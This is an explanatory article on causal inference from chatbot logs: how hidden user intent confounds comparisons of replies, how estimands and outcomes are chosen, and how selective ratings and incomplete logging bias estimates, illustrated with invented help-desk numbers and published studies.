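# Estimating how a chatbot's replies affect its users from logs that do not record what the users wanted

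## What chat logs show and why raw comparisons mislead

Causal inference is the part of statistics that deals with what an action changes, rather than what merely accompanies it. For a chatbot, a typical causal question is whether more users would solve their problem if the bot answered them straight away instead of first asking what they meant. The cleanest way to answer this is a randomised experiment, in which chance decides who gets which reply. Many developers have not run one and have only a log, the stored record of conversations with whatever outcomes and settings they kept. Some users in the log got a direct answer and others got a question back, so it is easy to compare how the two groups fared. But this comparison can make the worse reply look better, because the two groups may have wanted different things to begin with.

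### What a log holds and what it leaves out

Almost every log contains the model's input and output text. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) lists other common fields: timestamps, token counts (tokens are the word fragments a language model reads and writes), model names, and records of any tools the model used. Among public research collections, WildChat, a set of a million ChatGPT conversations whose users agreed to share them, adds locations, request headers and scrambled internet addresses, according to *Priming, Path-dependence, and Plasticity* (2026), while the similarly large LMSYS-Chat-1M has much less of this metadata. Logs usually record even less about outcomes. A developer may have an occasional thumbs-up, or know whether the user came back with the same complaint.

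Chat logs often omit part of the model's input. The full input can include a system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), files, tool results and notes from earlier conversations, but a log may keep only the conversation. For instance, the donated companion-chatbot transcripts in *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) lack the configurations that users or platforms had set up, so the paper's results for the service Character.AI are averages over many personas that users had written.

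The notes that chatbots keep from earlier conversations, which vendors call memory, can reveal a lot about a user. *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait* (Dash, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,050 memory entries from ChatGPT users who had donated their data. It found no user request to remember anything for 96% of the entries, and 52% contained psychological information, such as a fear of failure over big career decisions. *Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (2026) reports a similar share of automatic entries, about 95% of 7,051. A model may therefore have information about a user's aims that the user never typed in the current conversation. If the developer stores the conversation but discards the notes, the analyst has less information about the user than the model had.

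Other facts never reach the developer. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) say they would have liked to account for users' gender and earlier experience with AI, but the platform does not collect either. Logs also don't record why someone opened the chat. Hidden intent is anything a user wants or knows that affects the outcome but that the log does not record.

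### Why a developer would want causal effects

The effects of a reply are hard to guess, even when the reply is only a clarifying question. *Is That Clear?* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 180 people used an assistant for everyday choices such as picking earbuds or an apartment. Half of them first had to answer two clarifying questions. Those participants felt better understood and were more satisfied. They also spent less time checking the answers and accepted more of them unchanged, including answers in which the researchers had deliberately violated a stated requirement. A developer who wants users' problems solved would want to know which of these effects is larger among real users.

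In education, logs leave out even more of what matters. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) describes a randomised trial by Bastani and colleagues with about a thousand high-school mathematics students. Access to a plain GPT-4 tutor raised scores on practice problems by 48% but lowered scores on a later exam, taken without the tutor, by 17%. A version that gave hints instead of solutions raised practice scores by 127%, with no detectable loss on the exam. A usage log would have recorded the practice sessions but not the exam.

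With emotional dependence, even the direction of cause and effect is unclear. Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, studied 391,562 messages from 19 users who reported psychological harm, and found that declarations of romantic interest were much more common in longer conversations. Such messages could keep people talking, or talking for very long could lead to such messages; the researchers allow for both. Phang and colleagues had a similar problem with over 3 million conversations. A small set of heavy users showed more and more emotional language over time, and the team could not tell whether the model or something in those users' lives was responsible. They also ran a 28-day randomised trial, which 981 people completed, in which they measured loneliness and dependence with questionnaires.

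Chat logs don't show most harmful decisions. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) searched 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for signs that users had acted against their own values on the model's guidance, and found them in 0.018%. They treat the figure as a lower bound, since a person who regrets following advice may never return to the chat to say so. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, the ones with more potential for this kind of harm got thumbs-up at above-average rates, so a thumbs-up is a poor measure of how the replies affected the user.

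Causal answers matter here because developers can act on them. Athey, Imbens and Ji (2026) observe in *Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* that a developer who learns that friendlier replies raise engagement can write "be friendly" into the system prompt. That instruction will raise engagement only if the friendliness itself caused the increase.

### Two possible replies to one user

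A user tells a company's help chatbot that an export keeps failing, and the bot either answers directly or asks a clarifying question. Y(direct) is 1 if the user would later solve the problem after a direct answer and 0 if not. Y(question) is the outcome the same user would have after a clarifying question. These are the user's potential outcomes, a concept that goes back to Jerzy Neyman in 1923 and that Donald Rubin later extended beyond experiments. The effect of the direct answer on this user is Y(direct) − Y(question).

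Nobody can observe that difference, since the user got only one of the two replies. But an analyst can hope to estimate its average over many users, E[Y(direct) − Y(question)], where E stands for the average.

Now suppose the company has two kinds of user in equal numbers. Urgent users need the export for a meeting in ten minutes. Exploratory users are trying out the product and have the afternoon free. Both type the same sentence. The bot, however, also reads a memory note that reveals which kind of user it is dealing with, and it tends to spare urgent users the extra question. The log drops the note. All the numbers here are invented:

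| | Urgent users | Exploratory users |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all users | 50% | 50% |
| Chance of getting a direct answer | 80% | 20% |
| Success rate after a direct answer | 50% | 80% |
| Success rate after a clarifying question | 40% | 70% |

Direct answers raise the success rate by 10 percentage points for both types of user. If the bot answered everyone directly, (50 + 80) / 2 = 65% would succeed, compared with (40 + 70) / 2 = 55% if it always asked a question. The true average effect of answering directly is therefore also +10 percentage points.

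In a raw comparison of the logged outcomes, however, direct answers look 8 percentage points worse than clarifying questions. Of the 1,000 users, 500 get a direct answer. These are 400 urgent users, of whom 200 succeed, and 100 exploratory users, of whom 80 succeed, for a success rate of 56%. The other 500 get a clarifying question. These are 100 urgent users, of whom 40 succeed, and 400 exploratory users, of whom 280 succeed, for a success rate of 64%.

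Urgent users succeed 30 points less often than exploratory users whichever reply they get, and they make up 80% of the direct-answer group but only 20% of the question group. Multiplying this 60-point difference in make-up by the 30-point difference in success shows that the mix of users lowers the direct-answer group's success rate by 18 points relative to the question group's. As a result, direct answers appear 8 points worse than questions when they are actually 10 points better.

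This kind of gap between a raw comparison and the causal effect is called confounding. It arises only when something affects both the reply and the outcome. If the bot had never seen the memory note and had chosen its replies regardless of urgency, urgent users would still have done worse than exploratory ones. But each reply would have gone to the same mix of users, and the raw comparison would have been 65% against 55%.

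Such reversals occur in real data. The textbook *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) reanalyses a well-known dataset on a job-training programme, in which participants earned about $8,506 less than non-participants. Adjusting for the recorded background variables changed the estimate to a gain of about $1,068, with a wide margin of error. For chatbots, Athey and colleagues imagine a bot that gives more facts to people with a history of homework questions. If those people are also more engaged, facts will seem to raise engagement, even though adding facts to a conversation about a relationship may not. Jin and Syrgkanis (2026), in *The Partial Testimony of Logs*, describe a reader who likes concise prose, picks a model known for it, and then rates the summary highly.

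A problem similar to the dropped memory note occurs in recommender systems, the software that picks which product or video to show. Such a system's choices depend only on the data it is given, so in principle no confounder should be hidden. Merkov, Rohde and colleagues (2025), in *Confounding is a Pervasive Problem in Real World Recommender Systems*, show how ordinary engineering can introduce a hidden one. In their simulation, a team lets the recommender use an extra piece of user information for a day, decides it isn't worth the trouble, and trains the next version on that day's log without it. The new version's estimates of which recommendations work are wrong, and the click rate falls. The click rate recovers a day later, once the training data come from a system that also ignores the extra information.

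### Propensity and overlap

The propensity of a reply is the probability that the deployed chatbot gives it to a particular input. In the example, the propensity of a direct answer is 0.8 when the note marks the user as urgent and 0.2 when it marks the user as exploratory. An analyst who had the note could compare users of the same type: 50% against 40% among urgent users, and 80% against 70% among exploratory ones. Averaging the two differences with equal weights recovers the +10. Without the note, the analyst can only count replies, which gives an estimated propensity of 0.5 for everyone.

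Comparing like with like also requires overlap, which means that each kind of reply had a real chance of going to each kind of user. The example has overlap, since even the rarer combinations occur 20% of the time. If the bot had always answered urgent users directly, the log would contain no urgent users who got a question, and no adjustment could produce the 40% in the table.

These two requirements are in tension. Storing more of what the model read makes it more believable that nothing important is hidden. But conversations are extremely detailed data, and *Overlap in observational studies with high-dimensional covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) shows that overlap gets harder to satisfy as the number of recorded characteristics grows. This is because, with enough detail, the people who got one treatment start to look systematically different from those who got the other.

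### Why more conversations of the same kind do not help

Collecting more data makes an analyst more confident in the raw difference without bringing it closer to the true value of +10 points. The usual 95% interval around the raw difference runs from about −14 to −2 points with 1,000 conversations, and from −8.2 to −7.8 with a million.

A better formula would not solve this problem. Suppose a second company has users who are all alike and a bot that actually chooses between the two replies by coin toss. Its users succeed 56% of the time after a direct answer and 64% after a question, so the true effect is −8 percentage points. Its log would look the same as the first company's, with the same sentence from every user, the same fifty-fifty split and the same success rates. Any calculation that uses only the log must give both companies the same answer, but their true effects differ, so the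 answer must be wrong for at least one of them. In such cases, statisticians say that the data do not identify the effect.

Jeunen and London (2023), in *Offline Recommender System Evaluation under Unobserved Confounding*, tested this with 2 million simulated interactions, two possible recommendations and one hidden user trait. A standard estimator, using propensities counted from the log, picked the worse recommendation unless the system that produced the log had chosen nearly at random. The usual diagnostics did not detect the error. One of them checks whether the propensities match how often each action occurs in the log, but propensities counted from that log necessarily match.

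One source of information that can help is an instrument, a variable that changes the reply, is unrelated to hidden intent, and affects the outcome only through the reply. Suppose the help company gives a randomly chosen half of its accounts a new system prompt that makes direct answers more common. Urgent and exploratory users are then equally likely to have either prompt, so if the accounts with the new prompt solve more problems, the extra direct answers are the natural explanation. Athey and colleagues give the example of a prompt that promotes friendliness, which makes replies friendlier on average but not in every case. An instrument can usually be used to estimate the effect only for the users whose replies it changed, who may not be typical of the rest.

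A reply policy is the rule, usually partly random, by which a chatbot turns its input into a reply. Off-policy evaluation estimates how a new policy would do from data that an old one produced, typically by giving some logged conversations more weight than others. This lets a developer compare many candidate policies without trying each on live users. In the example, 60% of users succeed under the current policy, and 65% would succeed if the chatbot always answered directly. Off-policy evaluation correctly predicts the 65% with the propensities of 0.8 and 0.2, but with the 0.5 estimated from the log it predicts 56%, so the company would reject a change that helps its users.

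## Choosing the effect and the outcome to measure

In the help-chatbot example, a direct answer raises a user's chance of solving the problem by 10 percentage points. If the company made the bot answer everyone directly, the overall success rate would rise by only 5 points, from 60% to 65%, because half of the users already get direct answers. Both numbers are correct, and an analyst has to decide which one the company needs before choosing a method. Statisticians call the exact causal quantity that an analysis tries to estimate the estimand.

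### Five meanings of "the effect of the reply"

Political scientists face the same choice when they run experiments in which people talk to a chatbot. Fresh and Shin (2026), in *What Is the Causal Effect of a Conversation?*, define the quantities that such a study might be after. Five of them matter most for a developer, and each would serve the help company for a different decision:

| Effect of | Formula | Decision for the help company |
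|---|---|---|
| A reply policy | E[Y(π) − Y(π′)] | Whether to replace the current bot or system prompt |
| One message, with the history held fixed | E[Y(h, a) − Y(h, a′)] | Whether to answer or ask at this point in a conversation |
| A feature, such as tone | E[Y(d) − Y(d′)] | Whether to make replies friendlier |
| Cumulative exposure to a feature | E[Y(e) − Y(e′)] | Whether to cap the number of clarifying questions |
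| A whole conversation | E[Y(c) − Y(c′)] | Whether a kind of exchange that users complain about really harmed them |

Here Y(π) is the outcome a user would have if policy π produced the bot's side of the conversation. The history h is everything that came before the bot's message, and a and a′ are two messages the bot could write next. The letter d stands for a level of the feature, e for a total amount of it, and c for a complete transcript.

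The policy effect is the easiest to estimate, since a developer can assign policies at random. It also describes something the developer can deploy. But it combines the effects of everything the new policy changes, so a good result for a "friendly" system prompt may come mostly from longer replies rather than friendliness. Each policy also has to stay the same during the comparison. Fresh and Shin give the example of a bot that learns which arguments work on people who distrust elections and then uses them on later participants, who are in effect talking to a different bot.

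The +10 in the running example is a message effect. It covers everything that follows from the message, so Y(question) includes the user's response to the question and the bot's next answer. Comparing only conversations of equal length would remove part of the effect, because a clarifying question makes the conversation longer.

Holding the history fixed is hard because almost every conversation is unique after a few turns, which leaves nothing to compare it with. Fresh and Shin suggest grouping histories by some summary, such as how civil the exchange has been so far, and estimating an effect within each group. The average over groups then depends on how common each group is, so two companies could get different averages even if their users reacted identically within each group. The summary can also leave out something important, as the help company's log leaves out the memory note.

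### The therapist and the troll

Fresh and Shin's main example is a study of whether uncivil political conversation changes what people think of democratic institutions. Each participant talks to a randomly assigned chatbot, either civil or uncivil, and then takes a survey. A 40-year-old therapist and a 22-year-old internet troll both get the uncivil bot, which opens the same way with each of them. The therapist soon steers the conversation towards politeness, while the troll replies with an insult and the exchange escalates. Only the troll has a very uncivil conversation, even though both were assigned the same bot.

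Suppose half the participants resemble the therapist and rate their trust in democracy at 70 out of 100, while the other half resemble the troll and rate it at 40. Suppose nothing a chatbot writes changes either rating. Average trust is then 55 among both the people who got the civil bot and those who got the uncivil one. The difference between the two groups is zero, which is the correct effect of being assigned to one bot or the other.

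Now suppose the researcher wants the effect of the conversation itself, and uses the transcripts to compare people who got the uncivil bot. Average trust is 70 among those whose conversations stayed polite and 40 among those whose conversations turned hostile. Hostility seems to lower trust by 30 points, though in this example it has no effect. Random assignment made the people who got each bot alike, but the participants helped decide which conversations turned hostile.

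Cumulative exposure has the same problem. A help-desk user who received four clarifying questions probably had a vaguer or harder problem than a user who received one, so a lower success rate after four questions is not evidence that the questions did harm. Random assignment to a bot can still serve as an instrument for hostility, but it estimates the effect only for compliers, who are people like the troll whose conversations change with the bot they are assigned.

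### Why a feature never varies alone

The effect of a feature such as tone is also hard to isolate, and would be even if replies were assigned to users at random. Changing how friendly a reply is requires changing its text, and the new text will usually differ in other ways too.

Fong and Grimmer's *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments* illustrates this with made-up campaign adverts shown to voters at random. Some adverts attack the opponent, and half of all adverts discuss policy. An attack lowers turnout from 50% to 39% in adverts that discuss policy, and from 40% to 35% in those that don't, so its average effect is −8 percentage points. But only a quarter of the attack adverts discuss policy, compared with two-thirds of the others. As a result, turnout is 36% among people who saw an attack and about 46.7% among the rest, a raw difference of −10.7 points. The voters in the two groups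 were alike, but the adverts differed in more than the attack. The raw difference is sure to equal the average effect only if the adverts' other features are unrelated to the attack or have no effect on turnout.

It isn't always obvious which features count as "other". Fong and Grimmer regard the harsh tone of an attack advert as part of the attack, so adjusting for tone would be a mistake. Similarly, Nakamura and Imai (2026) argue in *GenAI Powered Dynamic Causal Inference with Unstructured Data* that changing a passage's ideological orientation necessarily changes its rhetoric, framing and substance, so the effect has to include those changes.

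The help company wants to compare direct answers with clarifying questions, and part of the difference it wants to evaluate is that only a direct answer proposes a fix. Either reply could open with an apology, so the company can reasonably ask for the effect with apologies held fixed. It also has to specify which direct answers it means, since there are thousands of ways to write one. A natural choice is to average over the answers the model actually produces.

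One remedy is to use many texts. Fong and Grimmer looked at 29 survey experiments in two leading political science journals and found that 97% used a single text per condition, so the result depends on that text's quirks. In their own experiment, they tested whether mentioning an American commitment to Hong Kong raised support for its protesters, and wrote the commitment in 100 different ways. Support rose by 5.2 points on a 100-point scale, and by 2.7 points when they repeated the study. The texts with the commitment also mentioned more dates from around 1990, which could have affected the result. Because some texts had dates and others didn't, Fong and Grimmer could adjust for this afterwards, and the estimates fell only slightly, to 4.7 and 2.5.

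An analyst can only adjust in this way for features that someone has thought of. Imai and Nakamura (2024), in *Causal Inference with Generative Artificial Intelligence*, try to adjust for the rest automatically. They have an open language model reproduce each text word for word and record its internal representation, a long list of numbers that the model computes as it does so. They can't adjust for the whole list, because it reveals whether the text has the feature whose effect they are estimating, and then no text with the feature has a comparable text without it. Instead, they train a neural network to compress the list into a summary that helps predict the outcome but leaves out that feature, and then compare texts with similar summaries.

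Imai and Nakamura applied this method to 5,291 ratings of politicians' biographies and estimated that a military background raises a candidate's rating by 4.9 points out of 100, with a 95% interval from 1.9 to 8.6. Two older methods gave −4.3 and +45.7 on the same data, and the second is hardly believable on a 100-point scale. However, when they simulated a feature that overlapped heavily with the others, every method did badly, including their own, because no method can hold the rest of a text fixed if the feature can't change without changing the rest too.

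Guo, Marmarelis and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Causal Effects of Text Interventions Leveraging LLMs*, define the effect through an instruction to a language model to rewrite each text, such as "make this angrier and keep everything else". The estimand is the average outcome under the rewritten texts minus the average under the originals. This makes the comparison concrete, but they acknowledge that the language model may change more than instructed. Because nobody has read the rewritten texts, a prediction model has to estimate their outcomes, and they tested it only on partly simulated data.

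None of this solves the problem of hidden intent. Fong and Grimmer point out that researchers who study texts have an advantage because they can measure every confounding feature in the text itself. But their method and Imai and Nakamura's both require texts that reached readers at random, or at random given what the analyst has recorded about the readers. The help company's log doesn't meet this condition. Even if an analyst perfectly separated directness from tone and length, urgent users would still be overrepresented among those who got direct answers.

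### What to use as the outcome

The example so far assumes that the company knows who solved the problem. In practice it would have to choose a measure. Few people press the thumbs-up button, which is the obvious choice. *Reading Between the Lines* (2025) reports that users of Cider Chat, a coding assistant, rated about 0.6% of turns, in 2% of conversations. A rating may also cover more than a single reply. The Claude ratings that Sharma and colleagues analysed applied to entire conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different reply.

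Users comment on replies in their own messages far more often than they press feedback buttons. *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful* (2024) found such comments in 454 of 1,000 multi-turn conversations from LMSYS-Chat-1M and 485 of 1,000 from WildChat. But users have to write again to comment, and *Interactions with Generative Information Retrieval Systems* (2024) notes that they may leave once they have their answer. A clarifying question invites another message, while a good direct answer often ends the chat, so a measure based on these comments would miss many of the direct answers that worked.

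Return visits are just as ambiguous. A user who never comes back may have solved the problem or cancelled the subscription, and one who returns may like the product or still have a broken export.

Users' later behaviour is often a better outcome to measure than their ratings. The company's servers record whether each user's export went through, even if the user never rates anything. The analyst still has to choose a time limit. An export that works after an hour is a success for a user who is exploring but useless to one who needs it urgently. Too short a limit also misses delayed harm, like the lower exam scores in the tutoring trial.

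A developer can survey users about whether the fix came in time, which no server log records, but many people ignore surveys. A developer could also combine several measures. *Causal Inference for Experiments with Latent Outcomes* (2025) sets out a framework for this, in which each measure captures the hidden real outcome with some error. The framework assumes, among other things, that these errors are unrelated to how people would really have fared under either treatment. Users with urgent problems could violate this assumption if they were less likely to succeed and also gave lower ratings than their results deserved.

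### When only some users leave a rating

Missing ratings can mislead even when replies are assigned at random. Suppose the help company randomly gives 1,000 users a direct answer and another 1,000 a clarifying question. As before, 65% succeed after a direct answer and 55% after a question. Everyone who leaves a rating gives a thumbs-up for success and a thumbs-down for failure. In this example, we invent the share of users who leave a rating. Among users who succeed, it is 10% after either reply. Among users who fail, it is 20% after a direct answer, because they have a wrong answer to vote down, but only 10% after a question, because more of them close the window.

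| | Direct answer | Clarifying question |
|---|---|---|
| Users who succeed | 650 | 550 |
| Thumbs-up | 65 | 55 |
| Users who fail | 350 | 450 |
| Thumbs-down | 70 | 45 |
| Share of ratings that are positive | 48% | 55% |

Direct answers are 10 points better, but the ratings make them look 7 points worse. The coin toss made the two groups of 1,000 users alike, but the reply then influenced who left a rating. Selective rating distorts a comparison most when this happens. If 20% of the users who failed had left a rating after either reply, the share of positive ratings would have been 48% for direct answers and 38% for the other reply. Both would be about 17 points too low, but the gap between them would be close to the true one.

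The company could notice that 13.5% of users left a rating after a direct answer and only 10% after a question, which is a warning sign, but it could not work out the true success rates from the ratings alone. For instance, 65 thumbs-up and 70 thumbs-down from 1,000 users would also fit a success rate of 50%, if 13% of successful users and 14% of the others had left a rating.

In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) tried to recover a chatbot's average quality from simulated thumbs ratings. The plain average of the ratings was wrong by 25 to 43 percentage points. Their statistical models were still wrong by 22 to 33 points with little outside information about who rates, but rough prior knowledge of the response rates reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points.

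To compare two replies, a developer would need those response rates separately for each reply. The developer could estimate them by contacting a small random sample of all users, including those who left no rating, and following up until nearly everyone in it has said whether their problem was solved. In the example, the developer would find that after a direct answer, 10% of users whose problem was solved leave a rating, compared with 20% of those whose problem was not. Dividing the 65 thumbs-up by 0.10 and the 70 thumbs-down by 0.20 then recovers the 650 successes and 350 failures.

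## Checking how hidden intent reaches the reply

The help company's raw comparison is wrong because urgency affects both the reply and the outcome. The company can't stop urgency from affecting the outcome, but a user's meeting in ten minutes can affect the reply only if something the bot reads reveals it, as the memory note does in the example. An analyst who has everything the bot read can therefore remove the confounding without knowing what any user wanted.

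### Why the complete input is enough

A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software around it picks one at random according to those probabilities, repeating until the reply ends. The reply therefore depends only on the complete input (the conversation, system prompt, memory, files and tool results) and the random draws. The draws come from a random number generator, which has no information about the user.

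Now take all the users whose complete input was identical. Some may be in a hurry and some not, but the model has no way to treat them differently, so chance alone decided who got a direct answer and who got a question. With C for the complete input and H for hidden intent,

P(direct | C, H) = P(direct | C).

Within such a group, the users who got a direct answer are a random sample, as in an experiment. Their success rate estimates the average of Y(direct) for everyone with that input, and the same holds for clarifying questions.

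In the running example, all users typed the same sentence, so their complete inputs differ only in the note. Comparing users with the same note therefore recovers the true effect of +10 percentage points in both groups.

This works even if the notes are unreliable. Suppose they are wrong about one user in ten of each type, and the bot still goes by the note:

| | Note says "urgent" | Note says "exploratory" |
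|---|---|---|
| Urgent users | 450 | 50 |
| Exploratory users | 50 | 450 |
| Success after a direct answer | 212 of 400 (53%) | 77 of 100 (77%) |
| Success after a clarifying question | 43 of 100 (43%) | 268 of 400 (67%) |

Each group now contains both types of user, and the analyst can't tell them apart. The difference is still +10 points in each group, because within a group the bot's replies couldn't depend on a user's type.

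Merkov and colleagues make the same point about recommender systems. If the system doesn't use some fact about users, an analyst can safely ignore that fact, even if it has a large effect on clicks. A chatbot user's deadline, mood or expertise likewise confounds the effect of a reply only if it affects the model's input.

The argument covers one reply at a time. The user's next message depends on what the user wants and on the first reply, and it becomes part of the input to the second reply. An analyst can apply the argument again to the second reply by using the complete input to that reply. The argument does not apply to a total such as the number of questions in a whole conversation, because users partly determine it.

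### Inputs that the log dropped

The most obvious way to lose this protection is to throw away part of the input. Ma, Frauen and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Driven Treatment Effect Estimation Under Inference Time Text Confounding*, analyse a medical version of the problem. Doctors chose treatments using test results and patient histories, but a medical chatbot has only a typed description such as "I feel dizzy". Comparing treated and untreated patients with the same description gives a biased answer, and Ma and colleagues give a formula for the bias. For the help company, where everyone typed the same sentence, it is:

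bias = (average Y(direct) among users who got a direct answer − average Y(direct) among all users) − (average Y(question) among users who got a question − average Y(question) among all users)

= (56 − 65) − (64 − 55) = −18 percentage points.

This equals the gap between the raw difference of −8 and the true effect of +10. The company can't do this calculation from its log because it doesn't know the 65 and the 55. But a missing input is harmless if the users who got each reply were typical of everyone with the same logged text, because both brackets are then zero. Ma and colleagues can correct the bias because they also have a dataset with the patients' full details.

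A missing system prompt can cause the same problem as a missing note. If the company gives a new prompt to business customers first, the prompt is related to who the user is, and business customers may succeed more or less often for other reasons. A similar problem arises when the company pools conversations from a version of the bot that reads memory and one that doesn't. Merkov and colleagues simulated this with two versions of a recommender, only one of which used an extra piece of user information, and trained both on the combined log. The simpler version performed worse throughout the test. Training each version on its own log solved the problem but left less data for each.

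Large systems also split decisions between components. Merkov and colleagues describe a recommender in which one team predicts clicks and another predicts purchases, each from its own set of user features. Each team then overlooks features that influenced the recommendation through the other team's model. Similarly, a chatbot service might route some conversations to a stronger model based on the customer's account type. The log then has to record which model answered so that the analyst can compare replies from the same model.

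Comparing token counts is a simple way to detect missing input. If a stored conversation comes to 300 tokens but the log shows that the model read 1,900, the analyst is missing about 1,600 tokens. Another possible check is replay, which means running the model again on the stored input. The company can prevent such gaps by storing the exact request that the software sent to the model, along with the model version and sampling settings. If that takes too much space, it can store the system prompt's version number and a copy of the memory notes instead. The copy must date from just before the reply, because later notes may include things the user said afterwards.

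### Text reduced to labels

Even when a log contains the full text, analysts often replace it with a few labels and counts. Two log studies from 2026 show what this can leave out.

In *What Makes a Question Curious?*, Borah, Ramchandar and colleagues (2026) studied curious questions from chatbots, meaning questions that invite reflection, such as "What assumptions are you making?". They tested whether users show more curiosity after these than after ordinary questions, which include clarifying questions like the help bot's. They paired each curious question with an ordinary one from the same model family and broad topic, identified by keywords, choosing the closest match on features such as the length of the user's previous message, the number of questions in it and its position in the conversation. They then used a language model to judge whether the user's next message showed curiosity.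 In WildChat, it did so about 12 percentage points more often after a curious question than after an ordinary one.

The matched conversations still differed. In the LMSYS data, the user messages before curious questions were longer by half a standard deviation, while analysts usually aim for a difference below a tenth. Borah and colleagues accept that a user's interest or a task's complexity could explain both the chatbot's question and the user's response, and they present their results as associations. The labels were also coarse. When they sorted 121,669 chatbot questions by the preceding context, 79% fell under "other".

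*Informal learning emerges in everyday human–LLM interaction* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) examines 128,569 conversations about coding and writing. It looks at replies that help users do the work themselves, for example by explaining why some code fails, and at whether users then test or extend ideas of their own. Its turn-by-turn models adjust for how engaged the user's previous message was, the task, whether the user had opened with a wish to learn, the position in the conversation, and the dataset or chatbot. When the user's previous message was passive, such as a brief acknowledgement, the odds that the next one tested or extended an idea were 2.9 times as high if the reply included an explanation.

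Chen and colleagues also found that users who were already engaged were more likely to get a helpful reply, so they had to adjust for engagement. They acknowledge that they observed the replies rather than assigning them, and that the logs don't show users' prior knowledge, motivation or goals outside the conversation.

Some of these gaps are less worrying under the complete-input argument, because motivation that left no trace in the input can't have influenced the reply. The risk comes from traces that were in the text but not in the labels. For example, "I don't get why this fails" and "just fix this" could have the same topic, length and position, but a model will probably answer them differently, and the people who wrote them probably differ in what they do next.

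The log contains both the text and the reply, so an analyst can check for this problem by training one classifier to predict the kind of reply from the labels and another to predict it from the full text. If the full text gives better predictions on new conversations, the model was responding to something the labels don't capture. This is a confounder only if it also affects the outcome, but the analyst should assume that it might. Developers need to keep the original text for this check, since nobody can reconstruct it from the labels.

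### Why the full text is hard to adjust for

Using the whole text creates the opposite problem. In the running example, 500 users share each complete input, so both replies occur in each group. Athey and colleagues note that in real deployments, each user's context and query are effectively unique. The model may well have had a real chance of giving a user either reply, but the log contains no other user with the same input for comparison.

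Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, uses the WildChat and LMSYS logs to test whether users stop writing after a chatbot refuses a request. Kireyev turns each opening message into an embedding, a list of 1,024 numbers that represents its meaning, adds a risk score from a moderation tool, and uses both to compare refusals with answers to similar messages. For the model Koala-13b, users were 21 percentage points less likely to continue after a refusal than after an answer. Comparing similar messages reduced the gap to 3 points, which could be due to chance. People who send risky requests tend to write less afterwards whatever the reply, so most of the original gap didn't come from the refusals.

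The model Vicuna-13b refused 537 of 2,207 risky opening messages, but requiring similar meanings and almost equal risk scores produced only 61 pairs. In one pair, the model refused a request for a violent speech once and answered the same request, word for word, once. Pairs like this come closest to the ideal comparison. Another pair matched a request for something "bad" to say when cursing at neighbours with a request for something "harmful" to say when destroying someone's house. The two embeddings had a similarity of 0.90, where 1 means identical, but a model could reasonably treat the request about the house as worse. Kireyev lists features that the embedding misses as a possible source of error.

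Some models' refusals were also not random enough. Llama-2-13b-chat refused 68% of risky messages, and for nearly half of the risky messages the estimated probability of a refusal was above 90%. Almost nobody who sent a message in that group got an answer, so Kireyev couldn't estimate the effect precisely. Better text matching can't fix this, because there are too few answered messages to compare with the refused ones.

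### Users who choose the model or try again

The random draw keeps users' hidden intent from biasing the comparison only if users can't influence which reply ends up in the log. Many services let users choose the model, and those who want short answers may pick a terse one. Jin and Syrgkanis study this case. If the log records the model's name, an analyst can compare replies from the same model to the same input, so the user's choice of model no longer biases the comparison.

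Sampling settings need the same check, because users who change them might also be more likely to keep going after a refusal. Kireyev notes that LMSYS let users adjust the temperature, which controls how random the model's choices are, but didn't record the values they chose. WildChat did record the temperature, and at least 99.6% of conversations with each model Kireyev studied there used the default.

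The regenerate button is harder to deal with. Suppose the help bot has no memory and tosses a fair coin to choose between its two replies. Urgent users who get a question press regenerate once, exploratory users never do, and the log keeps only the last reply. The logged reply is then a direct answer for 75% of urgent users and 50% of exploratory users. If the success rates for each reply are the same as before, the logged success rate is 62% after direct answers and 60% after questions. The apparent effect is +2 points instead of +10, even though the bot chose replies the same way for everyone.

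A developer can detect missing replies by checking whether the model generated more replies than the log contains. To fix the problem, the developer can store every reply in order and compare users by the first one they got. Pressing regenerate is then counted among the things that happened after that reply.

Kireyev's results show how much persistent users can affect an estimate. For GPT-3.5-turbo on risky WildChat messages, refusals seemed to make users 8 percentage points more likely to continue, though with a very wide margin of error. Of the messages that followed a refusal, 41% were empty, which made the model try again, and 78% of the rest repeated or escalated the request. When Kireyev compared refusals only with answers given to different users, the estimate fell to about 2 points.

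### Human agents who step in

At some help desks, an employee can edit the bot's draft before the customer sees it. The employee may have information that the model didn't receive, perhaps from an angry phone call that morning. If employees replace clarifying questions with direct answers for the customers who sound most desperate, urgency affects the reply even if the model's input gave no sign of it.

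To find these cases, the company needs to store both the bot's draft and the text the customer received. It can then compare customers by the draft, whatever the agent did with it. This comparison measures the effect of the draft with the agents' corrections included. If agents often overrule the bot, that effect is smaller than the effect of the final reply. Leaving out the edited conversations would be a mistake, because the agents chose which ones to edit.

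If an agent takes over after the customer has read the bot's reply, the reply may have caused the takeover. If so, the takeover is part of the reply's effect, and the analyst should leave it in.

### Adjusting for what the reply changed

Analysts can also introduce bias by adjusting for something that happened after the reply. Suppose a coin toss gives 1,000 help-desk users a direct answer and another 1,000 a clarifying question, and, as before, 65% of the first group and 55% of the second succeed. After a direct answer, 500 users solve the problem at once and leave. The other 500 write again, and 150 of them eventually succeed. After a clarifying question, all 1,000 write again and 550 succeed.

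The coin toss made the two groups alike, but an analyst might still try to compare similar users by keeping only the conversations in which the user wrote again. This removes the users for whom direct answers worked best. In the remaining conversations, the success rate is 30% after direct answers and 55% after questions, so direct answers look 25 percentage points worse.

Both 2026 log studies adjusted for conversation length somewhere in their analyses. Borah and colleagues listed the total length of the conversation among their "pre-treatment" features, although a question can easily make a conversation longer. They also matched on the length of the chatbot's reply, which is part of the reply.

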